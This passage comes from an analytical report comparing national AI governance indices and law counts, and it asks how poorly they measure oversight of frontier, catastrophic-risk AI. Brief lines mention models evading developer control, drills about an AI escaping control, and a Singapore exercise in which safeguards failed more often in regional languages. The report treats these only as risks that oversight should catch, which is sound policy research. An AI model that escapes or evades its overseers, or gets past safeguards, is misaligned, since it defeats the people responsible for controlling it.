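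The international comparison also misses SB 53, the most relevant US law on catastrophic risk, because the 25 laws that put the United States first in the G20 are all federal and SB 53 is a state law. Of the eight laws in the table, only the Take It Down Act could be among the 25.

### How legal systems change the count

The EU AI Act, Europe's most relevant law, is probably missing as well. Since August 2025 it has required developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. Stanford's chart of national totals has no entry for the European Union, so the act presumably adds nothing to the figures for France, Germany or Italy, even though it applies in all three. The totals for South Korea (17) and China (one) are also a poor measure of how much each country governs AI. The count covers legislation, and China has made at least some of its binding AI rules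 through regulators. In March 2025, for example, Chinese regulators issued mandatory rules on labelling AI-generated content.

Counts also depend on how a legislature divides its work into bills. Stanford's timeline lists three laws that California enacted on the same day in October 2025 (SB 243, AB 853 and AB 621). Italy's national AI law, passed the month before, covers government strategy, the use of AI in particular sectors, copyright and criminal penalties, but counts as one law. If California had combined its three measures into one bill, its count would be lower by two and its residents would have the same protections. Stanford HAI acknowledges this problem with omnibus bills, and also warns that one major law can matter more than dozens of narrow ones.

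A law that encourages AI adds as much to the count as one that restrains it, as in the Vibrancy Tool's legislation indicator. Japan's total, for example, includes a 2025 act that promotes AI research and use, sets out responsibilities for government and business, and creates a strategy headquarters under the prime minister.

Deregulation can raise the count of US federal AI regulations. Stanford's examples for 2025 include an executive order that replaced the previous administration's order on safe AI and directed agencies to suspend or rescind conflicting actions taken under it. They also include an order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and an export rule on advanced chips and certain model weights that the government rescinded in May 2025. The total of 58 regulations for 2025 is therefore not evidence of stricter control, since federal policy was moving toward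 looser control.

Counts also record when a law passed but not what happened next. Colorado enacted one of the first broad state laws on algorithmic discrimination in 2024, then postponed its main compliance dates to mid-2026 while legislators considered changes. A count of enacted laws would be the same if Colorado had enforced the law at once.

### What counts are good for

These figures are most useful for studying how much attention legislatures give AI, and when. US states passed fewer than ten AI-related laws in 2020 and 150 in 2025, an increase far too large to attribute to drafting habits. The sevenfold jump in congressional witnesses between 2022 and 2023 fits the arrival of ChatGPT and similar products in late 2022. Comparing one legislature with itself over time also avoids much of the difficulty of comparing different legal systems, as long as the counting method stays the same.

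Writing AI laws may also help a legislature respond faster to a new danger, because members and staff learn about the technology, the companies and the likely objections. California fits this argument, since it passed 62 AI-related laws between 2016 and 2025, more than any other state, and also passed SB 53. But it is only one case, and it is home to several of the leading frontier developers, which could explain both its interest in AI and its decision to regulate them.

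A low count of AI laws can be more informative than a high one. Missouri and Rhode Island had passed no AI-related laws by the end of 2025, so neither is likely to have had a statute on frontier AI. If a state has passed 20 such laws, a reader has to read them to find out whether any covers frontier AI. But a low count is not very informative for a country such as China, which regulates mainly through its ministries.

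The records behind the counts could support a better measure. Digital Policy Alert's system already stores each law's text, its policy objectives, the responsible agency and the passages used to justify each classification. A researcher could add fields for whether the law binds developers of general-purpose models, what it requires them to do before release, and who can stop them. The search would need to include regulations, state laws and EU law. Most countries would probably score zero, and the interesting differences would be among the few jurisdictions that host frontier developers.

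## Expert surveys of ethics and human rights

Expert surveys recruit researchers to read each country's laws on AI and determine whom they bind and whether anyone carries them out. A keyword search can find laws that mention AI, but it can't answer those questions. The most extensive expert survey on AI is probably the Global Index on Responsible AI, which the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation in South Africa, first published in 2024. Financial Nigeria reported the release of the second edition in Cape Town on 8 July 2026.

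*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) defines responsible AI as AI that people develop, use and govern with respect for human rights, so that it includes everyone, benefits the public and does not harm people. A mass-casualty attack would count as harm, so catastrophic risk fits the concept, but very little of the score measures it.

### How the 2026 edition gathers evidence

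Researchers in 135 countries and territories answered up to 382 questions each about the period from November 2023 to September 2025. They had to back every answer with a public source, usually in the country's own language. A coordinator or regional supervisor and then a second reviewer checked the answers, and a central team looked for inconsistencies between countries. The result was 68,138 data points on 376 government frameworks (laws, policies, strategies and guidelines), 828 government initiatives and 615 initiatives by civil society organisations. Governments had no say in whether the index covered them, although Canadian and British public bodies helped to pay for it.

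Basing scores on public sources is a clear improvement on a database that governments fill in themselves, because a reader who doubts a score can look up the evidence. But the scores can miss some oversight of frontier models, since a confidential test may leave a researcher nothing to record.

The accompanying methodology, by Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026) and also titled *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, sets out 38 indicators. One is a penalty. The other 37 belong to five dimensions: Trust and Safety, Labour and Skills, Inclusion and Diversity, Ethics and Sustainability, and governments' own use of AI in public services. Each dimension counts for a fifth of the score and combines three pillars:

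dimension score = 0.6 × AI policy + 0.1 × civil society engagement + 0.3 × enabling conditions

The first two pillars use the researchers' answers. Enabling conditions are broader facts about a country, such as the rule of law and cybersecurity, which the index takes from other organisations' datasets.

The 2024 edition covered 138 countries across three dimensions and 19 thematic areas. It scored frameworks mainly on whether they existed and were enforceable, counted the work of companies and universities as well as civil society, and used background conditions to adjust scores instead of including those conditions in the average. Adeleke and colleagues therefore advise against comparing total scores between the editions. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Global Index on Responsible AI 2024* (2024) lists major gaps in ensuring the safety, security and reliability of AI systems among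 its ten main findings.

### How a policy earns its points

The AI policy pillar has 17 indicators, and a country can earn up to 22 points on each:

| What earns the points | Maximum |
|---|---|
| Type of document, and whether it is binding | 12 |
| Application across sectors | 1 |
| Consultation with stakeholders | 1 |
| Provisions for carrying it out, such as a responsible body or a budget | 1 |
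| Coverage of the indicator's themes | 1 |
| Government initiatives, at two points each | 6 |

A guideline earns seven of the 12 points for type, and a draft earns one. A framework that exempts defence and security loses 10% of its points. If a country's only framework applies to the state but not to companies, or the reverse, the framework score usually halves. These rules address several faults of simple law counts, since a binding law earns more than a guideline and a researcher has to check whom the law covers.

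Two of the rules work less well. When a country has two frameworks on a subject, the index averages their scores. A country with a perfect binding law, worth 16 points, could add a good guideline worth 9 and its framework score would fall to 12.5, even though nobody has lost any protection.

The other problem is that every initiative earns two points, whatever its size, so three workshops on AI safety earn six points while a national institute that tests frontier models earns two. Adams and colleagues found training courses and workshops in 70 countries but independent oversight bodies in only 28. They warn that courses are no substitute for durable institutions, yet the formula scores the two equally.

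### Three points for safety

The indicator called "Safety and Security" is one of four policy indicators in the Trust and Safety dimension. Its share of the total, before any penalty, is

0.20 × 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.03

or 3%. A government that went from the worst possible score on the indicator to the best would gain three points out of 100. It could gain four by doing the same on AI literacy, because the Labour and Skills dimension has only three policy indicators to share the weight. The share of a country's electricity that comes from low-carbon sources also counts for 3%, exactly as much as its policy on AI safety.

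A safety law's requirements affect the score even less. Covering the indicator's themes earns one of the 22 points, or about 0.14 points of the total score. The institute that tests frontier models would add about 0.27 points.

Adeleke and colleagues match the indicator to a principle in UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, and summarise that principle as preventing "technical failures and vulnerabilities" throughout the life of an AI system. Neither that description nor the chapter on safety by Adams and colleagues mentions frontier models, dangerous capabilities or loss of control. The indicator's predecessor in the 2024 edition, "Safety, Accuracy and Reliability", had a longer definition. Adams and Stone (2025) write in *Safety Accuracy and Reliability Thematic Area Narrative* that this earlier indicator assessed what countries did to make AI safer through commitments to accuracy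 and reliability. They define a reliable system as one that works properly over a given time and gives consistent, repeatable results.

That definition doesn't mention the three subjects either. Its example of a good government framework is Japanese guidance on judging the reliability of AI in industrial plants. Adams and Stone do say that AI should not pose disproportionate risks under foreseeable misuse, and a researcher could stretch this to cover a model that helps someone build a weapon. But a reliable model could still be excellent at helping someone build one, so reliability is the wrong measure of that risk.

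Some neighbouring indicators are less relevant than their names suggest. "Human Oversight and Determination" is about keeping people in charge of decisions that algorithms would otherwise make, such as who receives a benefit, not whether anyone could shut down an AI system that resisted. If this indicator, "Impact Assessments" and a general cybersecurity score are added to "Safety and Security", the total is only 10.2%.

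The index credits one law that bears directly on frontier AI, the EU AI Act. It counts the act as evidence for ten indicators, including "Safety and Security", in each EU country it covers, whereas Stanford's count of national laws seems to leave the act out. But the credit would be almost the same if the act placed no duties on developers of the most capable models. Counting the act separately for each country also inflates the trend. About 30 countries gained a safety framework between the two editions, ten of them in Europe, and nine of those ten did so through the act.

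### The penalty for misuse by governments

The index also takes points off governments for using AI in ways that pose an unacceptable risk to human rights, the rule of law or democracy. The categories include mass biometric surveillance, social scoring, discriminatory public services, AI-driven cyberattacks and AI weapons. Researchers could record one case per category. One case multiplies a country's score by 0.96, two by 0.93, three by 0.91, and four or more by 0.90.

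The penalty determined which country ranked first in 2026. The Netherlands averaged 77.23 across the five dimensions (81.60, 80.51, 72.25, 83.67 and 68.14), but the maximum penalty reduced its score to 69.51 and put it fifth.

| Country | Average of five dimensions | Multiplier | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 77.23 | 0.90 | 69.51 |
| France | 75.61 | 0.93 | 70.32 |
| Norway | 75.26 | 1.00 | 75.26 |
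| Italy | 72.71 | 1.00 | 72.71 |
| Myanmar | 12.20 | 0.96 | 11.71 |
| Turkmenistan | 11.31 | 1.00 | 11.31 |

The Netherlands has a public register of government algorithms, and people there can investigate the state and publish what they find. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that the Dutch government misuses AI more than Turkmenistan's does. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that this "detection bias" may count against open countries, while abuses elsewhere go unreported. Counts of near misses involving frontier AI have the same problem.

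The size of the penalty is also debatable. It depends on the number of categories rather than on how many people a system harmed. It is also proportional, so Myanmar loses about half a point for its one recorded category, while the Netherlands loses almost eight points for its four. Adams and colleagues concede that a country engaged in serious violations may still score relatively well.

Adeleke and colleagues sensibly apply the penalty after all the averaging, so that good results elsewhere can't fully offset documented misuse. Good results can still offset much of the misuse, since a country with the maximum penalty needs only an 11% higher average to make up for the penalty. Only governments can trigger it, so if a private developer lost control of a model, its home country would keep its full score.

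### Why Nigeria and Pakistan score above the United States

On Trust and Safety, Nigeria scored 63.45, Pakistan 61.15 and the United States 59.21. The penalty does not affect these scores, because the index applies it only to the final score.

The gaps are small. Three recorded initiatives on a single policy indicator add about 4.1 points to a dimension with four such indicators, nearly as much as Nigeria's lead of 4.2. Two initiatives would be enough to erase Pakistan's lead. Both countries also adopted safety frameworks between the two editions. The index counts only national or federal frameworks, so California's law on frontier developers does not raise the American score.

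The researchers may also have missed a government initiative or recorded it elsewhere. Adams and colleagues report an initiative on "Safety and Security" in only one of the two countries in the index's Northern America region, the United States and Canada, yet both governments set up AI safety institutes during the study period. An index of frontier oversight would need to include both institutes.

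The dimension covers access to redress, impact assessments, misinformation and violence, data protection and consumer protection as well as safety. The scores do show that, across these topics combined, the Nigerian and Pakistani governments have at least as much on paper as the American federal government. That may matter to a Nigerian whom an automated system has wronged, but it is not evidence that Nigeria could test a frontier model or stop its release, which the index was not designed to measure. Adeleke and colleagues state that the index does not assess how effective any of these measures are.

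Tests with alternative formulas changed some countries' ranks much more than others. Norway came first in every reported version. The United States, officially 27th, ranged from 21st to 33rd, and South Africa, officially 77th, from 48th to 79th. These ranges exclude the geometric mean, which moved the ranks most because it gives less credit for strength in one area when another is close to zero, and many countries have zeros in this data. The ranges also reflect only differences in method, not how far two researchers would disagree about the same country. Estimating that disagreement is a problem for models that combine several experts' ratings.

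### The case for putting present harms first

Adams and colleagues would probably disagree that safety deserves a much larger share. One of their main findings is that governments already treat AI safety as a technical matter of robustness, reliability and security, but do too little to govern the harms people suffer. They found credible evidence of unacceptable uses of AI by governments in 35 of the 135 countries, and more than half of that evidence involved mass biometric surveillance. Only 49 countries had a framework on misinformation and violence that AI makes easier, and only 29 of those had done anything to carry it out. Just 18% of countries required public bodies to disclose the algorithms they use.

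A good argument for this ordering is that the harms have identifiable victims today, many of whom have little power to complain. Adams and colleagues cite a UN figure that 38% of women have experienced online violence, and describe how AI-made sexual images and chatbots are making such abuse worse. In many of the other cases, the government does the harm. This should worry anyone designing an index of frontier oversight, because a state with complete power over its AI developers might score very well and use the same power to watch its citizens.

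Most governments also have little influence over frontier AI. In a foreword to the report, Robert Opp of the UN Development Programme points out that they deal with AI mainly as adopters. A ministry in Ghana can't delay a training run in California, but it can decide what to buy, tell people when an algorithm was used to judge them, and give them a way to appeal. Asking it to put catastrophic risk first would direct it to the problem it can do least about.

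Work on present harms can also help with catastrophic ones. Independent auditors, incident reports and courts that can obtain a company's records would be useful for both. In 2025, testers in a Singapore government exercise tried to get past the safeguards of AI systems in ten Asia-Pacific languages, looking mainly for cultural bias. They succeeded more often in regional languages than in English. The index treats the exercise as progress on linguistic diversity, but the results also point to a misuse risk, because a safeguard that works only in English won't stop someone who asks in another language for help with a weapon.

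The index's own figures only partly support its diagnosis. About 51% of countries had a framework on "Safety and Security", compared with 36% on misinformation and violence, which fits the diagnosis. But 53% had one on fairness and non-discrimination and 53% had one on human oversight, both of which concern harm to people. Countries were also almost as likely to have acted on misinformation and violence, where 47 had at least one initiative, as on safety and security, where 48 did.

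A more serious weakness is that "technical" safety can exclude catastrophic risk. The 51% of countries with a safety framework have addressed something like reliable software in factories and hospitals, but they may have done nothing about models that can help make a pathogen or evade their developers' control. So the finding that technical safety is getting attention doesn't show that catastrophic risk is getting any, and it doesn't justify giving that risk less. Whether a rare harm already has victims is also a poor guide to how much a government should do about it, because a first catastrophe would have no earlier victims.

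The ordering Adams and colleagues prefer still seems right for most of the 135 countries, but it is much harder to defend for the few that host frontier developers. Those countries' governments can act on both kinds of harm, and their failures could affect everyone else. The index has no way to treat these countries differently. By its own description, it "does not directly assess individual AI systems or the conduct of AI companies", so a reckless release by a developer would not change its home country's score.

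### The AI and Democratic Values Index

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy organisation, has published a similar index every year since 2021. The 2026 edition draws on 1,483 contributors and covers 90 countries, ten more than CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025). Rotenberg (2026), who directs CAIDP, explained in a May 2026 talk, *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance*, that the index rates each country on 12 metrics and places it in one of five tiers. Canada, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom are in the top tier.

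Several of the metrics measure whether a government has endorsed a document: the OECD's AI principles, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the Council of Europe's AI treaty and guidance on AI and privacy. Others measure whether it has put some of these commitments into practice, lets the public take part in policy, makes algorithms transparent and has an independent agency for AI. None mentions tests of frontier models, dangerous capabilities or the power to stop a release. An independent agency could do such work, but it could also spend all its time on privacy complaints. Rotenberg lists the UK's AI Safety Institute among that country's strengths, so the analysts evidently notice such bodies even though no metric covers them.

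Endorsements are easy to verify but also easy for a government to make. The United States signed the Council of Europe treaty in 2024, but according to Rotenberg, the next administration stopped engaging with it. CAIDP also campaigned for the treaty, so the index partly measures agreement with its publisher's cause. This is common in advocacy indices and doesn't make the metric wrong, since the treaty is legally binding and requires remedies for people harmed by AI.

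The two human rights indices share a purpose but rank some countries differently. Norway, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom do well in both, but Switzerland, Japan and Canada, all in CAIDP's top tier, rank 19th, 24th and 25th in the Global Index on Responsible AI. Canada reached the top tier even though its proposed AI law failed in Parliament, which Rotenberg attributes to existing strengths such as privacy law. The Global Index gives most of its weight to AI-specific policies, which probably explains part of the difference.

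CAIDP is stricter about letting strengths in some areas offset weaknesses in others. Rotenberg says a country that excludes civil society from AI policy cannot reach the top tier, however well it does on everything else. This minimum requirement is stronger than a penalty of at most 10%, and an index publisher could likewise make a safeguard against catastrophe a requirement for the top tier.

CAIDP's judgements can also draw on evidence outside the metrics. Rotenberg names the end of AI safety research programmes at federal agencies among the reasons for moving the United States down to the third tier. Whitford (2026) suggests in *States help buoy US’s ranking in global AI policy index* that state laws may have kept the country from falling further in what appears to be the same index.

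## National assessments that include AI safety

Three national assessments that measure AI safety have come out since February 2025: the Global Index for AI Safety, the AGILE Index 2025 and the World Internet Conference's scorecard. Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led the first two and co-led the third. The two indices each give countries a single total score, which hides most of what they contain about catastrophic risk. The scorecard has no total and comes closest of the three to measuring oversight of frontier AI.

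### The AGILE Index and its matching principle

The AGILE Index starts from the sensible idea that "the level of governance should match the level of development". *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) scores 40 countries on 43 indicators, up from 14 countries and 39 indicators in the first edition. The indicators are grouped into four pillars: the level of AI development, the governance environment, governance instruments such as laws and standards, and the effectiveness of governance.

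The principle implies that a country with more capable AI needs more governance. But the formula averages indicators into dimensions, dimensions into pillars and pillars into a total, so more AI development raises a country's total. A country with 90 on development, 30 on instruments and 60 on the other two pillars would total 60, the same as a country with 30 on development, 90 on instruments and 60 on the other two. Yet the principle implies that the first country has far too little governance and the second has more than it needs. If the first country's development score rose to 100 and nothing else changed, its total would go up by 2.5 points even though the mismatch had got worse.

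Zeng and colleagues apply the principle much better when they sort countries into types than they do in the total. They call Ireland, Israel and New Zealand "Governance Shortfallers" because AI research and use there have outpaced the rules.

Unlike the readiness rankings, AGILE also lowers a country's score for AI incidents, counted both in absolute number and relative to GDP. This indicator is half of the environment pillar and an eighth of the total before some rescaling, more than any other indicator. Still, half of the recorded incidents concern security, human rights or data governance. Middle-income countries average 72 on the environment pillar and high-income countries 71, even though high-income countries have stronger public institutions. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to lower exposure to AI risk in middle-income countries, but less press coverage could produce the same result.

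Only one of the 43 indicators is explicitly about AI safety, and it counts research papers on safety and security. It makes up about 1.7% of the total before rescaling, while the number of large AI systems a country has developed makes up about 2.1%. The indicator for comprehensive AI laws gives full marks to a law in force, whether its purpose is to govern AI or to develop it, and half marks to a published draft. The index does respond to deregulation, however. Zeng and colleagues cite the repeal of the 2023 US executive order on safe AI as one reason the United States fell to second place.

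### The Global Index for AI Safety

*Global Index for AI Safety* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applies the AGILE framework to safety alone. It covers 40 countries and has six pillars:

| Pillar | What raises a country's score |
|---|---|
| Governance environment | Good cybersecurity and few reported AI safety incidents |
| National institutions | A safety institute, network, laboratory or consortium |
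| Governance instruments | Laws related to AI safety, and technical or policy frameworks |
| Research | Publications and patents on AI safety |
| International participation | Taking part in up to ten declarations, commitments and meetings |
| Existential safety | A government strategy (60%) and company grades (40%) |

The last pillar is about preventing existential risk from AI, a subject most national indices omit. The government part of the pillar is blank for every country because Zeng's team found no government with a strategy for the problem. The company part uses 2024 grades from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation that campaigns on risks from advanced technology. Anthropic had the highest grade for existential safety, a D+. Google DeepMind had a D, OpenAI a D−, and xAI, Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu AI each had an F. Grades have hardly improved since,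 and a D+ is still the highest for existential safety in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

The *Global Index for AI Safety* looks for government strategies on catastrophic risk in 40 countries and finds none. It does not define what would count as a strategy, so readers can't tell whether a partial one would have earned any points. Since every government scores zero, this part of the pillar does not affect the ranking.

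Countries' scores on existential safety therefore differ only because of the company grades. Only the United States, China and the United Kingdom had a graded company, and the United Kingdom gets the credit for Google DeepMind even though DeepMind's parent company is American. So a country can gain points by hosting a developer with a D, while a country with no frontier developer has no company to be graded. This is backwards as a measure of national risk, because hosting a poorly graded developer adds to a country's exposure.

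### How a country scores 70 without a plan

The United States came first with 76.0, followed by the United Kingdom with 74.6, China with 72.7 and South Korea with 70.3. The index doesn't list its pillar weights. If the pillars count equally, as in AGILE, the missing government strategy lowers each country's score by ten points. South Korea, which also had no graded company, presumably scored zero on the existential pillar, so it would have had to average about 84 on the other five.

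A country can earn that much from institutions, papers and signatures. Nine of the 40 countries get credit for a national safety institution. Britain's deserves it, since according to the World Internet Conference it published research in December 2025 based on evaluations of more than 30 frontier systems. Argentina also gets credit, for an "Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security", but the source is an Argentine government notice about new tools against cybercrime. Argentina came 13th, just ahead of Italy. The cybercrime unit probably explains most of that ranking, because Argentina had no safety law or framework on the index's list and took part in none of the ten international activities.

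The laws are an even weaker sign of frontier oversight. The list includes Saudi Arabia's Anti-Cyber Crime Law, Thailand's Cybersecurity Act, the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act and a US Senate bill from the Congress of 2015–16, years before today's kind of frontier model existed. It omits the EU AI Act, which had entered into force six months earlier, so it shows no law for France or the Netherlands. The *Global Index for AI Safety* acknowledges that most of the laws concern cybersecurity and information security and that few laws specifically address AI safety.

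China had 9,521 safety publications and the United States 9,319, together more than half the total for the 40 countries. The keywords cover privacy, bias and reliability as well as alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and the control of AI agents. Some of this work could reduce catastrophic risk. But a paper counts for its authors' country even if no developer there uses it, and a patent on a safety technique may stop others from using that technique.

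Signatures take less effort to produce than any other kind of evidence. The ten international activities include the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, and two declarations on military AI. They also include the *Statement on AI Risk* and three meetings of scientists, which involved individuals rather than governments. Russia, Hungary and Finland each have one tick out of ten, for the *Statement on AI Risk*, and may have received it because a few academics signed, without any government action.

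No later edition of the index seems to exist. Its main researchers have moved on to the World Internet Conference's assessment, which fixes several of these problems.

### The World Internet Conference assessment

The World Internet Conference scorecard covers fewer countries, 24, in much more detail. Its six dimensions are institutions, technical safety and evaluation, verification and compliance, risk monitoring and response, accountability, and international coordination. These are divided into 22 secondary indicators, which are divided into 130 tertiary indicators. Each tertiary indicator is a fact that researchers could mark "Yes" or "No" for a country. The answers are current as of the end of August 2026.

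The answers determine a country's tier on each secondary indicator, from S (the highest) through A, B and C to D. Researchers start with the conditions for S and work down until the country qualifies. They don't count or weight the "Yes" answers, so a country can't reach a high tier by meeting many easy items if it lacks a required one. Strength on one indicator can't offset weakness on another either, because the scorecard doesn't add up scores or rank countries.

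The rules for evidence are also better than in most counts of laws. General cybersecurity and data-protection laws don't qualify for the AI items. EU regulations count for France, Germany and Italy, and regulations issued by ministries count as well as acts of parliament. Researchers may also include state and provincial laws, so a statute like California's SB 53 can contribute to the American result. For items about putting rules into practice, researchers need a record of an event since 1 January 2024, such as an enforcement decision or an exercise.

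The World Internet Conference treats Tiers S and A as "relatively stable arrangements". About two-thirds of the countries have such arrangements for setting standards and for monitoring risks, and more than half have them for coordination between agencies. Far fewer have them for stopping a dangerous system or learning from an accident. Only about a fifth (roughly five countries) have them for controlling deployment, and about a quarter (roughly six) have them for reporting incidents.

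### The rules for deployment control and incident reporting

These two results matter a lot for frontier oversight, so the conditions behind them are worth seeing in full:

| Tier | Deployment control | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|
| S | An approval or filing requirement, required risk mitigation, published access controls, arrangements to suspend or withdraw a system, and an actual suspension, withdrawal or restriction since 2024 | An official channel, a duty to report, arrangements to share information and a published record of handling an incident since 2024, plus either coverage of near misses or official responses to incidents in public databases |
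| A | An approval or filing requirement, arrangements to suspend and an actual intervention; or required mitigation, arrangements to suspend, an actual intervention and published safety-test or mitigation records | An official channel, a duty to report and a published record of handling an incident |
| B | An approval or filing requirement or required mitigation, plus published access controls, published test or mitigation records, or an actual intervention | A channel, a duty or a sharing arrangement; or both a published record and an official response |
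| C | Any one of an approval or filing requirement, required mitigation, published access controls or arrangements to suspend | A published record or an official response |
| D | Does not qualify for C | Does not qualify for C |

Under the deployment rule, a government can reach Tier A only if some authority has restricted an AI system; a law that allows suspension is not enough. This strictness is useful because it distinguishes powers that have been used from powers that exist only in law, which the OECD's policy database and Stanford's count of laws cannot do.

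But the intervention does not have to involve frontier AI or catastrophic risk. The scorecard counts decisions by data-protection, consumer and competition authorities, so blocking a chatbot that mishandled personal data would probably be enough. The approval requirement can apply to "high-risk or frontier" systems, and high-risk systems include ordinary software for uses such as hiring or medicine. A country could in principle reach Tier S with no power over the release of a model that helps people make weapons.

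The rule can also rank a government too low if it gets problems fixed without formal intervention. Suppose a state requires approval for frontier models, can withdraw them, and has persuaded every developer to fix serious problems before release. It can't get above Tier B because it has no formal intervention on record, while a state with a filing requirement, a power to suspend and one blocked chatbot gets an A. The preference for documented action is still reasonable, because an untested power may fail when used, but the tiers could put these two states in the wrong order for catastrophic risk.

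Near misses matter surprisingly little to the incident reporting score, even though the indicator's full name mentions sharing them. A country can reach Tier S without collecting any, as long as officials have responded to incidents in public databases. Tier A requires a published record of an incident, so a confidential reporting system for frontier developers, which might receive more reports of near misses, would not qualify unless officials also published something. This requirement is probably justified, because confidential systems are hard for outsiders to check.

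### The indicators tied to catastrophic risk

These are the conditions and results for the five indicators that the World Internet Conference ties to catastrophic risk:

| Indicator | What Tier A requires | Countries in Tier S or A |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research and risk modelling | A national research body or programme, an official report since 2024, and either dedicated funding or an official risk framework | Nearly half |
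| Adversarial testing | Published results from attacks on specific models and from tests of whole systems or agents; or system tests, official guidance and arrangements for assessment before release | Under 40% |
| Deployment control | An actual intervention, with rules behind it | About a fifth |
| Independent verification | Compulsory assessment or an official evaluation or certification scheme, plus continuing supervision or published findings | Over 40% |
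| Cross-border warnings and exercises | A multinational exercise with an AI scenario, plus an information-sharing agreement or joint guidance | Under 30% |

This is a decent list of the parts of frontier oversight, and a government could use it to find gaps in its own oversight. Incident reporting is a strange omission, since the scorecard links it only to misuse and crime, but the table lists only selected indicators.

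The results are hard to interpret because four of the five indicators are also listed under misuse or failures in critical systems. Only safety research is specific to catastrophic risk. A country could do well on the shared indicators by working on fraud or hospital software. For the exercises, researchers looked at reports from regional networks of computer emergency teams, so a drill about AI-written phishing emails would count as much as one about an AI system that had escaped its developer's control.

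Some of the scorecard's evidence comes from companies, because it is meant to measure the readiness of a whole country, including its businesses. A country can reach Tier A on adversarial testing with no public body involved if its developers publish the results of both attacks on their own models and tests on whole systems or agents. But frontier oversight is what the state does, so a country that leaves all the testing to developers has less of it than its tier implies. Voluntary certification schemes also count towards independent verification because the scorecard covers businesses, though a developer with something to hide could stay out of them.

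### What the tiers leave out

Researchers used only public information, so confidential tests of frontier models may not affect the tiers. Some countries' official websites are also harder to use than others, so a low tier may partly reflect the quality of a country's website.

A "Yes" shows that something exists, and for some items that somebody has used it, but not how good it is. Ten days of testing by three contractors and six months of testing by a large institute can both get a "Yes". One item on the scorecard, for example, is whether a country has an emergency plan or procedure that covers AI. The United Kingdom has a well-developed system of national risk planning, but *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) points out that its risk register treats AI as a chronic driver of other risks, not as an acute risk in itself. The UK currently prepares for a sudden AI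 crisis only through the separate National Capabilities Assessment, which covers the country's 23 response capabilities. A "Yes" for the UK would not show whether officials had planned for gradual harm or for a sudden emergency.

The scorecard also covers little of what happens before deployment. It has an item on safety assessment before release, but none of its 130 items directly concerns a government's power to stop a training run or the protection of model weights, the files a thief would need to run a copy of the model. The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents that the World Internet Conference cites as evidence of catastrophic risk began during tests and then affected real systems. Rules about approving products for customers might not have applied to those tests.

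The World Internet Conference describes military AI as an important part of AI safety governance but deliberately limits the assessment to civilian settings. A country could therefore reach the best tiers on the scorecard while its defence ministry ran frontier systems that no outside body had examined. Information about such systems would be hard to get anyway, and including the subject might have made cooperation between Chinese and Western experts impossible. The gap is still large because the assessed countries include most of the major military powers.

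### Who made the assessments

Six of the 11 people in the World Internet Conference's writing group also worked on both the AGILE Index 2025 and the Global Index for AI Safety. Similar findings about a country in all three publications are therefore weaker confirmation than similar findings from separate teams would be. A Chinese national science programme and the Beijing city government funded the two earlier indices.

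The scorecard also has close links with the Chinese state. Premier Li Qiang spoke at the opening of the organisation's November summit, as the state news agency Xinhua (2026) reported in *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit opens with shared vision of open, inclusive AI*. The contributors include people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, and from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax, which all develop AI models. Companies that regulators may have to restrain thus contributed to a publication that describes good regulation. Foreign contributors include Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, one of the co-leads, and members of SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. The World Internet Conference states that the findings do not represent the position of any country or institution.

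None of this is evidence that anyone manipulated the results. Any bias is more likely to be in the design of the tiers than in individual answers. To reach Tier S on laws, for instance, a country needs a cross-sector AI law or regulation, obligations for general-purpose or generative models, rules on synthetic content, a national strategy, ethical standards and a penalty or similar decision against a specific product. This favours states that regulate AI broadly over those with one strict law for frontier developers. Other rules favour other countries. The credit for published model tests, for example, should help the United States and the United Kingdom, where developers and public institutes publish many of them. Because the rules are public, a critic can change one and work out how the results would change. Checking the roughly 3,100 answers would take far more work, as the published report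 does not reproduce the evidence for each.

A second team could do that checking by scoring the same countries separately, but the World Internet Conference's assessment appears to be the only national scorecard from 2025 or 2026 devoted to frontier safety. Of the nearest alternatives, the *Global AI Governance Index (2026)*, from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, concentrates on the Global South and on building governments' capacity. Rost measures preparation for artificial sentience and found that no jurisdiction reached even the "Moderately Prepared" tier. Either method could be adapted to frontier safety, ideally starting with the few countries that host frontier developers, where a wrong tier matters most.

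## Why the rankings disagree about the United States and China

A wrong score would matter most for the United States and China. According to Zeng and colleagues, the two countries account for about 60% of the large AI systems developed over a year by the 40 countries in the AGILE Index. Five indices published in 2025 and 2026 rank both.

| Index | What it measures | Countries | United States | China |
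|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government AI Readiness Index 2025 | How far a government can harness AI to benefit the public | 195 | 1st (88.4) | 8th (76.3) |
| AGILE Index 2025 | AI development and its governance | 40 | 2nd (above 60) | 1st (above 60) |
| Global Index for AI Safety 2025 | Readiness for AI safety challenges | 40 | 1st (76.0) | 3rd (72.7) |
| Global Index on Responsible AI 2026 | Governance of AI in line with human rights | 135 | 27th (53.34) | 42nd (43.58) |
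| Global AI Governance Index 2026 | Capability, responsibility, inclusiveness and sustainability | 40 | 1st (77.5) | 2nd (71.4) |

Applying the index's weights to the pillar scores in the corrected table by Iida and colleagues gives China a readiness score of 76.3. The same table ranks China eighth, up from 23rd in 2024. Press reports from December 2025 placed China sixth, but they relied on the edition that Oxford Insights later withdrew.

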